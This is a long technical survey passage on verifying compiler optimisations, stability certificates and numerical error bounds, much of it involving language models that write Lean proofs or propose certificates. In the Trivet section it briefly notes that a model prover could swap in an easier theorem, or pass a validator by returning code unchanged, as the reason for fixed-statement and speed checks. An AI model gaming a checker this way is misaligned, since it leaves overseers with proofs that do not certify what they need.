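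Register allocation is the compiler step that assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) have the allocator also output a map from its new instructions to the original ones. Their validator works backwards through the code and collects the equations that must hold between variables and registers. Suppose the source computes z = x + y and then returns z − x, and the allocator puts both x and z in register A. The subtraction requires that z = A and x = A. But the addition overwrites A without changing x, so the validator cannot guarantee the second equation and rejects the allocation.

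CompCert's *Module Allocation* uses this method with an external allocator. The proof still depends on assumptions, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines possible errors in how CompCert models its source and target languages and calls such external algorithms. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for an avionics computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft.

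### Language models as provers

A language model can search for the proof that the compiler did not provide. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which combines GPT-5.5 with Lean. An ordinary program writes a Lean theorem stating that the target refines the source, together with a partial proof called a scaffold. The scaffold divides the proof into cases by where undefined behaviour can occur, completes the cases in which the source is undefined, and leaves holes in the others. The model must fill these holes with proofs that the source and target values are equal and that the target introduces no undefined behaviour. If Lean reports an error, the model tries again.

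Trivet accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it, it has no holes and uses only standard axioms, and the theorem and the two functions are unchanged. Without the last condition, the model could replace the theorem with an easier one. At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample with specific widths and inputs, and Lean evaluates both functions on it.

With a limit of two hours for each case, Trivet settled 147 of 148 transformations:

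| Transformations | Number | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Invalid, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Valid, variable width | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, variable width | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not tested |

The fixed-width comparison favours Trivet, because Liao and colleagues chose half of these cases to be difficult for solvers like the one in Alive2. On the 15 easier valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet's median was 463 seconds. Of the 15 harder ones, Alive2 proved five, while Trivet proved all 15 in a median of 492 seconds. Trivet is therefore most useful as a second step when Alive2 fails. It proved the division example above in 339 seconds.

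The scaffold also cut the average cost of a proof of validity from $13.23 to $1.47, and of a counterexample from $3.15 to $0.08, among loop-free cases that GPT-5.5 could solve with or without it. Without the scaffold, the model settled 26 fewer transformations in total.

Trivet handles only loops whose body is a single block of instructions, and the target must contain no loop. In one example, the source divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and then counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The target computes n ÷ (a × b) directly. The model has to find an invariant, which is a statement that stays true throughout the loop. With q as the count so far, it found

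q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a × b)⌋

Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so their sum stays the same. When the loop ends, x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q equals the target's result. This proof covers any number of iterations, whereas Alive2 checks only the iterations it unrolls.

In the unsettled case, the optimization replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with x × n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this counterexample in its five allowed attempts.

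Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the theorem describes LLVM correctly. The trusted base therefore includes the formal model of LLVM, which Liao and colleagues extended, and the program that generates the theorem. The formal model covers integer instructions but not memory or floating-point arithmetic.

### Models that propose optimisations

A model can also propose the rewrite itself, with a validator to filter out wrong ones. LPG, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, turns individual optimisations into general rules. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this example, where & and ⊕ are the bitwise operations "and" and "exclusive or":

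((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 becomes (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The rewrite works because 173 & 94 = 12 and 12 ⊕ 57 = 53. The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with A, B and C, and 53 with (A & B) ⊕ C.

In LPG, a language model suggests such rules, Alive2 checks them, and a simulator estimates whether the new code is faster. The model receives feedback when a check fails. The speed test is necessary because a compiler that returns every program unchanged would always pass the refinement check. The same problem arises when a validator's verdict is used as a training reward. LPG generalised 90 of 102 optimisations. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalised 74, while Hydra, an earlier system that searches through possible rules, generalised 35. Sixty-two of the 102 came from issues that users reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those solutions.

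Alive2 works with fixed widths, so it cannot prove that a rule holds for every width, but Trivet can. The 30 valid loop-free rules of variable width in Trivet's tests were generalised with the methods of LPG and Hydra.

### What remains unproved

Alive2 and Trivet compare one function at a time. This is enough for optimisations that stay within a function, because if every function refines its original, so does the whole program. But neither tool can check optimisations that cross function boundaries, such as copying a function's body into the code that calls it. A proof about LLVM's intermediate code doesn't cover the earlier translation from C or the later translation into machine instructions.

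Multithreaded programs are another gap. Leroy's proof for CompCert assumes that a program's behaviour depends only on its inputs, but a multithreaded program's behaviour can also depend on the order in which its threads run. Alive2 likewise does not model another thread changing the memory while a function runs.

A proof of refinement also depends on what the language's instructions mean. LLVM's specification is in English, and Lopes and colleagues identified at least five ways to interpret how one instruction treats poison. Different parts of the compiler relied on different interpretations, which caused it to produce wrong code in practice. The developers had to agree on one interpretation before anyone could say which optimisations were correct.

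Finally, a correct translation preserves the mistakes in its source. Leroy's theorem guarantees that the compiled code meets its specification if the source code does, but someone has to prove separately that the source code does. Refinement also doesn't constrain the target on inputs where the source has immediate undefined behaviour. For example, if a program divides by zero on some input, a validator will accept a target that does anything on that input.

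## Stability and safety certificates for dynamical systems

A dynamical system is a set of variables, called the state, and a rule for how they change over time. The rule might describe a pendulum, a power grid or an aircraft on autopilot. Engineers usually want to know whether the system returns to rest after a disturbance (stability) and whether it stays out of dangerous states (safety). Both questions concern infinitely many trajectories, and a simulation covers only one at a time. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates replace these questions with inequalities about individual states.

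### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Take this textbook system, where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change:

x′ = −6x + 2y
y′ = 2x − 6y − 2y³

Both rates are zero at the point (0, 0), so the system can rest there. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Its rate of change V′ follows from the chain rule and depends only on the current state, so nobody has to solve the equations. For V = x² + y²:

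V′ = 2x(−6x + 2y) + 2y(2x − 6y − 2y³)
= −12x² + 8xy − 12y² − 4y⁴
= −4(x − y)² − 8x² − 8y² − 4y⁴

No term in the last line is positive, and the sum is zero only at (0, 0). The distance from the origin therefore always shrinks, and every trajectory converges to the resting point. A claim about all starting points also requires V to grow without limit in every direction, as x² + y² does. Otherwise a trajectory could escape to infinity while V decreased.

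A barrier certificate is a function B that is nonnegative at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. No trajectory can reach an unsafe state, because B would have to fall through zero, where it is increasing. In the example, B = 1 − x² − y² proves that no trajectory starting within distance 1/2 of the origin ever goes beyond distance 1.

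V′ can also be zero at states away from the resting point. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give the example x′ = y, y′ = −x³ − y³. With V = x⁴ + 2y², the rate is V′ = −4y⁴, which is zero on the whole x-axis. The system is still stable, because y′ = −x³ on that axis, so every state there except the origin leaves it immediately. This argument is known as LaSalle's invariance principle, and Liu and Fitzsimmons turned it into a condition on higher derivatives that an SMT solver can check.

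### Sums of squares

Testing a candidate Lyapunov function at many sample points cannot prove that its inequalities hold everywhere. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, so a Lyapunov function often needs a further certificate for these inequalities.

One such certificate writes the polynomial as a sum of squares, as in the last line of the calculation above. A checker only has to expand the squares and compare coefficients. Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates*, give a less obvious example:

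4x⁴ + 4x³y − 7x²y² − 2xy³ + 10y⁴ = (2xy + y²)² + (2x² + xy − 3y²)²

To find the squares, label the rows and columns of a symmetric matrix with x², xy and y². Multiply each entry by its two labels and add everything up. The following matrix gives the polynomial above for every value of t, because x² times y² equals xy times xy:

| | x² | xy | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x²** | 4 | 2 | t |
| **xy** | 2 | −7 − 2t | −1 |
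| **y²** | t | −1 | 10 |

If the matrix is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues), it splits into squares. Every t from −6 to about −4.09 makes it positive semidefinite, and t = −6 gives the two squares above. The search for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, which optimises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices whose entries satisfy linear equations. The coefficients of V can also be unknowns. Since V′ depends linearly on them, a single program can search for V, a matrix for V and a matrix for −V′. SOSTOOLS is a widely used toolbox for this. The same technique gives bounds in global optimisation.

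Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their matrices reproduce the polynomial only approximately. In the example, a solver might return t = −5.0003, which can be rounded to −5, a value that also works. In general, a program rounds the entries to fractions and then adjusts them until the equations hold exactly. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) notes that this fails when the semidefinite program is not strictly feasible. Every solution then has a zero eigenvalue, which a tiny adjustment can make negative.

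Devadze and his co-authors first subtract a small multiple of some squares from the polynomial. They then decompose the rest numerically and use the subtracted squares to absorb the errors. The proof assistant Minlog checks the resulting exact fractions. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) also recovers exact fractions, for systems that combine continuous change with sudden switches.

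Often an inequality only has to hold in some region. The certificate can then include multipliers, much like those in linear programming. For example, 1 − x is nonnegative on the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 because

1 − x = ½(1 − x² − y²) + ½(1 − x)² + ½y²

and the first term is nonnegative on the disc.

Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. If the search fails, the candidate may therefore still be valid.

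### SMT solvers and δ-satisfiability

An SMT solver can instead search for a state that violates one of the conditions, much as Alive2 searches for an input on which a rewrite fails. Solvers such as z3 can do this exactly for polynomials, though the search can take very long. The exact problem is undecidable when a formula contains the sine function.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed a weaker problem that a program can always solve if every variable has finite limits. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two verdicts:

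- **unsat:** the formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the formula has a solution if each of its equations may be off by up to δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

The solver dReal implements this idea with interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each expression over a box of states. It discards boxes that cannot contain a solution and splits the others. Since the formula describes a violation, only "unsat" proves the candidate valid, and δ-sat is inconclusive.

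A solver can return δ-sat even for a valid Lyapunov function. Suppose V = x² and δ = 0.001. No x other than 0 satisfies x² ≤ 0, but x = 0.01 satisfies x² ≤ 0.001. Many researchers avoid this problem by excluding a small ball around the resting point, but the result then no longer proves that trajectories converge to the point itself.

Even an "unsat" answer depends on the solver's numerical code being correct. While building dReal, its developers found a standard C library that, in one rounding mode, computed sin(−2.437592) as more than 10⁵³. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, therefore had the solver produce a proof from its run, listing how it divided the region and why each part contains no solution. A separate program checked these proofs but could not confirm all the "unsat" answers.

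When V is a neural network, bound propagation is another option. It starts with limits on the inputs and calculates limits on the outputs layer by layer. For example, if u is between 0 and 1 and v is between 0.5 and 1, then u − v is between −1 and 0.5, so a neuron that computes max(0, u − v) outputs at most 0.5. If the upper limit on V′ is negative for every small box in the region, V decreases throughout the region. Linear bound propagation also tracks how each layer depends on the inputs, which gives tighter limits.

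### Learning from counterexamples

A checker can also help find a certificate. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a candidate and a checker searches for a state that violates the conditions. The learner adds this state to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the checker proves that no violation exists.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) built this loop into the solver, so that it could search for coefficients that work for all states. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) applies the loop to neural networks, training a Lyapunov function and a controller together, with dReal as the checker. According to *PolarNet* (2026), other researchers use networks that are positive by construction.

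The loop gives a proof only if the final check is complete. The first training stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when fewer than 1% of its tests find a violation, which produces a good candidate but not a proof.

Numerical learning can also fail on systems that require exact coefficients. Liu and Fitzsimmons give this example:

x′ = −x³ + x⁵y
y′ = −y³ − x⁶

With V = x² + y², the terms in x⁶y cancel, and V′ = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴. If a learner finds x² + 0.999y² instead, a remainder of 0.002x⁶y is left. This is negligible near the origin, but at (20, 20) it makes V′ almost two million, when V′ must be negative. The only quadratic functions that work are multiples of x² + y², so with more counterexamples the learner can get closer to the right coefficients but never reach them. Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore derive such constraints on the coefficients algebraically before the search begins.

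A learner that writes formulas can choose exact coefficients. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) trained transformers to write a Lyapunov function for a given system. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that such a function guarantees stability, but systematic ways to find one are known only for special cases. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (Mitrai and Tang, 2026) uses an optimisation solver to search through possible formulas and check each candidate during the search. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write barrier certificates.

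This domain suits language models because the certificate is short but hard to find. A refutation of a Boolean formula can take millions of tokens, while a Lyapunov function such as x² + y² takes only a few. Finding a Lyapunov function often requires recognising a useful pattern in the equations, and language models have many textbook examples in their training data. The proof that the function satisfies the required inequalities can be longer, but a separate program can often produce it.

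### SLyM

In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a language model to choose the terms of the formula and an optimisation program to calculate the coefficients. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on 30,000 pairs of systems and suitable terms, then added 820 examples that a local search had solved after the model failed. All training took 7.4 hours on one graphics card.

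For one system the model proposes the terms xeˣ, x and y². The program then fits the coefficients to give V = ⅙x(eˣ − 1) + y². Fitting them is a convex problem because V and V′ depend linearly on the coefficients. The program minimises the violations at up to 2,000 sample points. If none of the model's 50 proposals works, a local search adds, removes or exchanges terms.

Fu and colleagues gave every method five minutes per system and judged all candidates with the same test. The numbers of accepted systems were as follows:

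| Method | Published examples (109) | Synthetic, polynomial (400) | Synthetic, non-polynomial (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 92 | 218 | 108 |
| SOSTOOLS | 68 | 174 | Not supported |
| ANLC (neural networks) | 63 | 43 | 34 |
| Symbolic transformer of 2024 | 41 | 81 | 60 |

SLyM succeeds on 326 of the 600 synthetic systems, compared with 174 for SOSTOOLS. Much of the difference comes from systems that SOSTOOLS does not support, but SLyM also does better on the polynomial ones.

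Leaving the coefficients to the optimiser nearly doubled the number of synthetic systems the model solved after the first stage of training, from 153 when it had to write complete functions to 297 when it wrote only the terms. The same change raised the 2024 transformer's score from 141 to 263.

These numbers come from an acceptance test that combines SMT and interval checks with dense sampling and a numerical search for violations, so they are not counts of proofs. Fu and colleagues do not report how many candidates passed a formal check alone. The comparison between methods is still informative because the same test applied to all of them.

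Some of SLyM's functions are easy to verify by hand. For the textbook system at the start of this section, it found V = x⁴ + y⁴:

V′ = −24x⁴ + 8x³y + 8xy³ − 24y⁴ − 8y⁶

Neither x³y nor xy³ can exceed x⁴ + y⁴. The two mixed terms therefore add at most 16(x⁴ + y⁴), which is less than the 24(x⁴ + y⁴) subtracted.

### LLM2Cert

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to propose a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. An ordinary program turns the certificate's conditions into separate statements, each of which must receive a formal verdict. SMT solvers try to prove some of them, and the model writes Lean proofs for the rest. The model cannot change the statements while it is proving them.

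Their running example is a system with two control inputs, u and v:

x′ = y + u
y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v

Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within distance 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed

B = 1 − x² − y², u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²)

This leaves four conditions to prove:

1. The inputs stay within their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) is always between −1/2 and 1/2.
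2. B is nonnegative at the start. It is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
3. B is negative in the unsafe disc. Every point there is more than 1.8 from the origin, so B is below −2.
4. B increases wherever it is zero, which is on the circle x² + y² = 1.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth involves a cosine, which z3 does not support. dReal does, but it needs finite limits on the variables, and the problem sets none. A third solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds, so the model had to write a Lean proof. The rate of change of B is

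B′ = 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y²

On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms are at least x² and y², which add up to 1. The product xy is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so B′ is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The model's first two proofs failed because of a wrong theorem name and a syntax error, and Lean accepted the third.

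Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems and verified certificates for 81. They then gave the SMT solvers the same 81 certificates and up to 15 minutes per condition. The solvers failed to prove 22 of them, all for non-polynomial systems. Lean on its own verified 64 of the 81, so each method verifies some certificates that the other does not.

Detailed error messages helped the model repair many more Lean proofs. Its first proof had failed for 26 conditions. It repaired one of these proofs when told only that the proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when the messages also classified the error and suggested existing theorems.

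The exact conditions also reduced the number of valid results from older methods. Of the 51 problems that at least one of five earlier systems supported, those systems verified 19 by their own standards. Only 11 of these results remained valid without tolerances or excluded regions, while LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 problems. All four certificates from the method based on linear bound propagation remained valid.

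The trusted base includes the SMT solvers as well as Lean's kernel. The solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the verified problems, and LLM2Cert accepts their "unsat" results without a certificate.

### Limits

The number of state variables is a major obstacle. For a polynomial of degree six, the sum-of-squares matrix has up to 10 rows with two variables, 286 with ten and 1,771 with twenty. Published tests provide little evidence about large systems. Cao and colleagues collected 233 benchmark entries, of which 29 had five or more variables. Only seven of those remained after they removed duplicates and systems whose extra variables added no real difficulty. They built 14 new non-polynomial systems with five to ten variables, and LLM2Cert verified eight. LLM2Cert failed on 24 systems across the whole benchmark, but it ran out of time on 19 of them, so some of those may be solvable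 with a longer limit.

Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) cites an example with two variables and quadratic equations. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) shows that even when such a function exists, the degree required can be arbitrarily high for systems of two cubic equations. Both papers conjectured that stable homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, always have a polynomial Lyapunov function.

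Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped them discover:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³
y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

Trajectories circle the origin, moving away from it near the x-axis and towards it near the y-axis. Each full turn brings them closer overall. A Lyapunov function has to compensate for the direction, and this one does:

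V = (x² + y²) × exp(−10xy/(x² + y²))

The rate of change of V is −2(x² + y²)V. Liu and Fitzsimmons proved that no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for this system, and Lean checked the result. A search limited to polynomials therefore cannot succeed, but a language model can also propose exponentials and ratios of polynomials. Liu and Fitzsimmons also give a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) likewise uses a ratio to prove the stability of a non-homogeneous system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

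A different certificate can show that a system is unstable, which a failed search cannot. If some function W never increases along any trajectory and is lower at some state than at the resting point, a trajectory from that state cannot converge to the resting point. For x′ = x, the function W = −x² has both properties. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025) used such functions to disprove global stability for random systems with up to ten variables.

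These certificates all prove properties of equations, which may not match the physical system. A proof about a drone does not cover wind, sensor delays or a worn motor unless the model includes them. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by requiring one certificate to work for a range of values, such as every possible mass between two limits. LLM2Cert supports this for fixed parameters but not yet for random disturbances. Engineers still have to test the model against measurements, because no checker can detect effects missing from the equations.

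## Rigorous error bounds for numerical answers

A numerical program almost never returns the exact solution of an equation, because floating-point numbers cannot represent values such as √2 or 1/3 exactly. A checker that tested whether x² is exactly 2 would reject every answer. A useful certificate therefore proves the weaker claim that a true solution exists within a stated distance of the number returned.

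### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
[a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

The computer rounds the lower end of each result down and the upper end up. With three decimal places, 1 ÷ 3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying that range by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the exact answer, 1. Since this rounding can only widen a range, the final range always contains the exact result.

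The range can be much too wide if a variable occurs more than once, because the rules treat each occurrence as if it could have a different value. If x is in [0, 1], then x − x gives [−1, 1] instead of 0, and x(1 − x) gives [0, 1], although its value never exceeds 1/4. Rewriting x(1 − x) as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x occurs only once, gives the exact range [0, 1/4]. Splitting [0, 1] into equal pieces also helps. The upper limit for x(1 − x) falls to 0.30 with ten pieces and to 0.255 with a hundred.

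### Proving that a root exists

If the computed bounds on the range of f over an interval exclude zero, f has no root there. If they include zero, f may or may not have a root. Rudolf Krawczyk published a test in 1969 that can prove it has one.

Choose a number Y close to 1/f′, where f′ is the slope of f near the suspected root, and let g(x) = x − Y f(x). As long as Y is not zero, g(x) = x exactly when f(x) = 0. For an interval X with midpoint m, compute

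K(X) = m − Y f(m) + (1 − Y f′(X)) × (X − m)

where f′(X) is a range that contains the slope of f at every point of X. By the mean value theorem, K(X) contains g(x) for every x in X. If K(X) lies strictly inside X, then X contains exactly one root.

For √2, let f(x) = x² − 2, X = [1.4, 1.5], m = 1.45 and Y = 0.345:

m − Y f(m) = 1.45 − 0.345 × 0.1025 = 1.4146375
1 − Y f′(X) = 1 − 0.345 × [2.8, 3] = [−0.035, 0.034]
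(1 − Y f′(X)) × (X − m) = [−0.035, 0.034] × [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.00175, 0.00175]
K(X) = [1.4128875, 1.4163875]

This is strictly inside [1.4, 1.5]. Since g is continuous and maps the interval into itself, its graph must cross the line y = x, which gives a root. The slope of g is between −0.035 and 0.034, so g moves any two points of X closer together. It would leave two roots where they are, so there can't be a second one.

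Every root in X is also in K(X), so the checker can repeat the test on the smaller interval. With m = 1.4146 and Y = 0.3535, a second round puts the root between 1.41421 and 1.41422. For X = [1.5, 1.6] and Y = 0.323, K(X) is about [1.418, 1.422]. This does not overlap X, which proves that X contains no root.

The certificate consists of the midpoint 1.45, the number Y = 0.345 and the radius 0.05. A bad choice of Y can make the test fail, but it cannot make the test pass when there is no root. For instance, Y = 0 gives K(X) = X for any function, and the test fails because X is not strictly inside itself.

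The same formula works for a system of equations, except that Y and f′(X) become matrices and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the argument about crossing a line. The interval Newton test is similar but divides by f′(X) instead of multiplying by Y.

### A small residual can hide a large error

The residual measures how far an approximate solution is from satisfying the equations. The error is its distance from the true solution, which the user usually cares about more. Take these two equations:

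x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. But x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by a residual of only 0.0001, even though the error in each variable is 1. Such a system is ill-conditioned, meaning a tiny change in the equations can greatly change the solution.

An approximate inverse turns a residual into an error bound. Write the system as Ax = b, let r be the residual of the proposed solution, and let e be the difference between the true solution and the proposed one, so that Ae = r. For any matrix R,

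e = Rr + (I − RA)e

where I is the identity matrix. Measure a list of numbers by its largest absolute value, and a matrix by the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If the size q of I − RA is less than 1, then A is invertible, so there is exactly one solution, and

size of e ≤ (size of Rr) ÷ (1 − q)

In the example, the exact inverse has rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000). If R is this inverse, q is 0 and Rr is (−1, 1), so the bound equals the true error, 1. Rounding 10,001 to 10,000 raises q to 2, and the test fails. An ill-conditioned system therefore requires a very accurate R.

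Checking this certificate gives the user a guarantee but saves no time. For a dense system, multiplying R by A takes about three times as many operations as solving the system by elimination.

### Equations whose solutions are functions

The solution of a differential equation is a function, which no finite list of numbers describes exactly in general. Newton–Kantorovich arguments, named after Leonid Kantorovich's work of the 1940s, extend the test to this case. Suppose the nonlinear part of the equation is quadratic, as in the equations for an incompressible fluid. If the true solution is the approximate one plus a correction h, then

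Lh + N(h, h) = r

L is the linear part of the equation near the approximate solution, N is the quadratic part and r is the residual. The proof needs three numbers:

- ε is an upper limit on the size of r.
- κ is the most by which the inverse of L can magnify a function.
- c limits the quadratic part: N(h, k) is never larger than c times the size of h times the size of k.

The equation can be rewritten as h = L⁻¹(r − N(h, h)). The right-hand side maps every correction of size at most ρ to another of size at most ρ if κ(ε + cρ²) ≤ ρ, and it brings any two such corrections closer together if 2κcρ < 1. If both conditions hold, exactly one solution lies within distance ρ of the approximate one.

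Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues used such an argument in *On the non-uniqueness of solutions … II* (November 2026) to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids, allow two different flows to start from the same initial velocity with no outside force. The initial velocity is not smooth, but both flows are smooth at every later time.

One of the flows is self-similar, meaning that it keeps its shape as it spreads, so it does not change in suitably rescaled coordinates. It is unstable because a certain small disturbance grows in those coordinates roughly like t^0.235, where t is the time since the start. The disturbance vanishes as t approaches zero, so the disturbed and undisturbed flows have the same initial velocity.

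For the self-similar flow, Cadiot and colleagues obtained ε = 6 × 10⁻¹², κ = 164 and c = 0.08. With ρ = 10⁻⁹, both conditions hold:

164 × (6 × 10⁻¹² + 0.08 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 9.84 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≤ 10⁻⁹
2 × 164 × 0.08 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ < 1

Much of the work went into bounding the inverse of L. They first added a correction built from 26 functions to L so that they could prove the sum was invertible. To remove the correction, they approximately solved the linear equation for each of the 26 functions. The remaining error was at most 0.0005, far below the 0.1 the argument allowed.

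Interval arithmetic confirmed the numbers. The residual is a sum of much larger terms that almost cancel, so adding their ranges directly would have given a bound too loose to be useful. The program therefore combines the terms as polynomials, so they cancel before it computes a range. Cadiot and colleagues published the approximate solutions and the checking code, so anyone can repeat the check.

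An older example is the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped set that appears in simulations of a three-variable weather model from 1963. Nobody could prove that the model behaves as the simulations suggest until Warwick Tucker did in 1999. His program covered part of a plane with small rectangles and computed ranges for where trajectories from each rectangle next cross the plane. Trajectories can linger near one resting point for arbitrarily long, so he replaced step-by-step simulation near that point with a formula and bounded its error.

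### Neural networks and fluid singularities

A fluid equation has a singularity, or blows up, if a smooth flow develops an infinite velocity or an infinite derivative in finite time. A computer cannot store infinite values, but it can sometimes compute the shape of the flow as it approaches them. *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains* (2025) illustrates this with the equation u′ = u². Its solution u = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T, but u × (T − t) is always 1. In a fluid, rescaling both the solution and space can leave a finite, smooth profile. A program can approximate this profile, and a proof must then show that an exact blow-up solution exists near the approximation.

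*Singularity Formation* (2026) describes how two earlier papers did this for the Euler equations (which describe fluids without viscosity) in a region with a boundary. That proof is complete, but its profile did not come from a neural network. According to Cadiot and colleagues, the main computer-assisted singularity proofs for fluids used classical numerical methods, as did their own proof. They describe neural networks as "another promising route".

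A physics-informed neural network takes a position as input and outputs the approximate solution's value there. Training adjusts the network to make the residual small at many sample points. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) reports that specially trained AI systems found many new singularity candidates in simpler fluid equations. These are only candidates because a small residual at the sample points does not bound the residual elsewhere or the error in the solution.

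Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, used a network to find a candidate solution to the Euler equations in unbounded space. In the blog post *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), Anandkumar explains that such networks often converge to a trivial solution. A fluid at rest, for example, satisfies the equations exactly, so its residual is zero. The researchers added constraints to steer the network away from trivial solutions. They then converted its output to splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, because splines allow tighter certified bounds.

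No one has yet proved that their candidate is stable, though Ganeshram and colleagues reduced the proof to a large but finite list of estimates. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have since proved, with heavy AI assistance, that three-dimensional Euler flows can blow up without an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) links to a readable proof and a Lean formalisation. The theorem answers the question that motivated the network's search without certifying the network's profile.

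The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can also blow up without an outside force. Tao describes the strategy as building an approximate solution numerically and then using rigorous perturbation theory to make it exact. The Lean part has about 600,000 lines, but Faisal reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) that it assumes a particular numerical profile exists. Alpöge and Buckmaster had published only a cryptographic hash of that profile, which commits them to a file without revealing it, and they had not published the interval-arithmetic check. Liu also notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that the numerical part was missing. Until Alpöge and Buckmaster release it, others can check the argument from the profile to the blow-up, but not the bounds on the profile.

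OpenAI's September 2026 proof of blow-up with an outside force treats the residual as the force, so there is no error to bound. *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out that any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force is chosen this way. The difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth, and OpenAI published a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines that its flow meets both conditions.

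### What a model would have to provide

For a finite system of equations, a model would provide an approximate solution, an approximate inverse and a radius. The checker computes the error bound itself instead of relying on the model's estimate. It can also compute the inverse with an ordinary numerical library, so the model does not have to write out a large matrix. The test catches a bad inverse, so errors in the library cannot lead the checker to accept a false bound. The interval arithmetic must be correct, including its rounding and its evaluation of functions such as sine.

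One fixed checker can handle all such systems, but differential equations are harder. Cadiot and colleagues needed a new mathematical argument to bound the inverse for their equation. A model would have to supply that argument, for instance as a Lean proof, along with the numbers it depends on.

The method can fail even when the approximate solution is very accurate. For example, the equation (x − 1)² = 0 has a double root at 1, but the slightly different equation (x − 1)² = −0.000001 has no real root. Krawczyk's test can never succeed on an interval around a double root, because the slope there is zero.

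Size is another obstacle. A system with a million unknowns may have only a few million nonzero coefficients, but its inverse can have a trillion nonzero entries, which take up 8 terabytes in standard double precision. Splitting a region to get tighter ranges is also impractical in high dimensions, because dividing the range of each of 20 variables into ten pieces produces 10²⁰ boxes.

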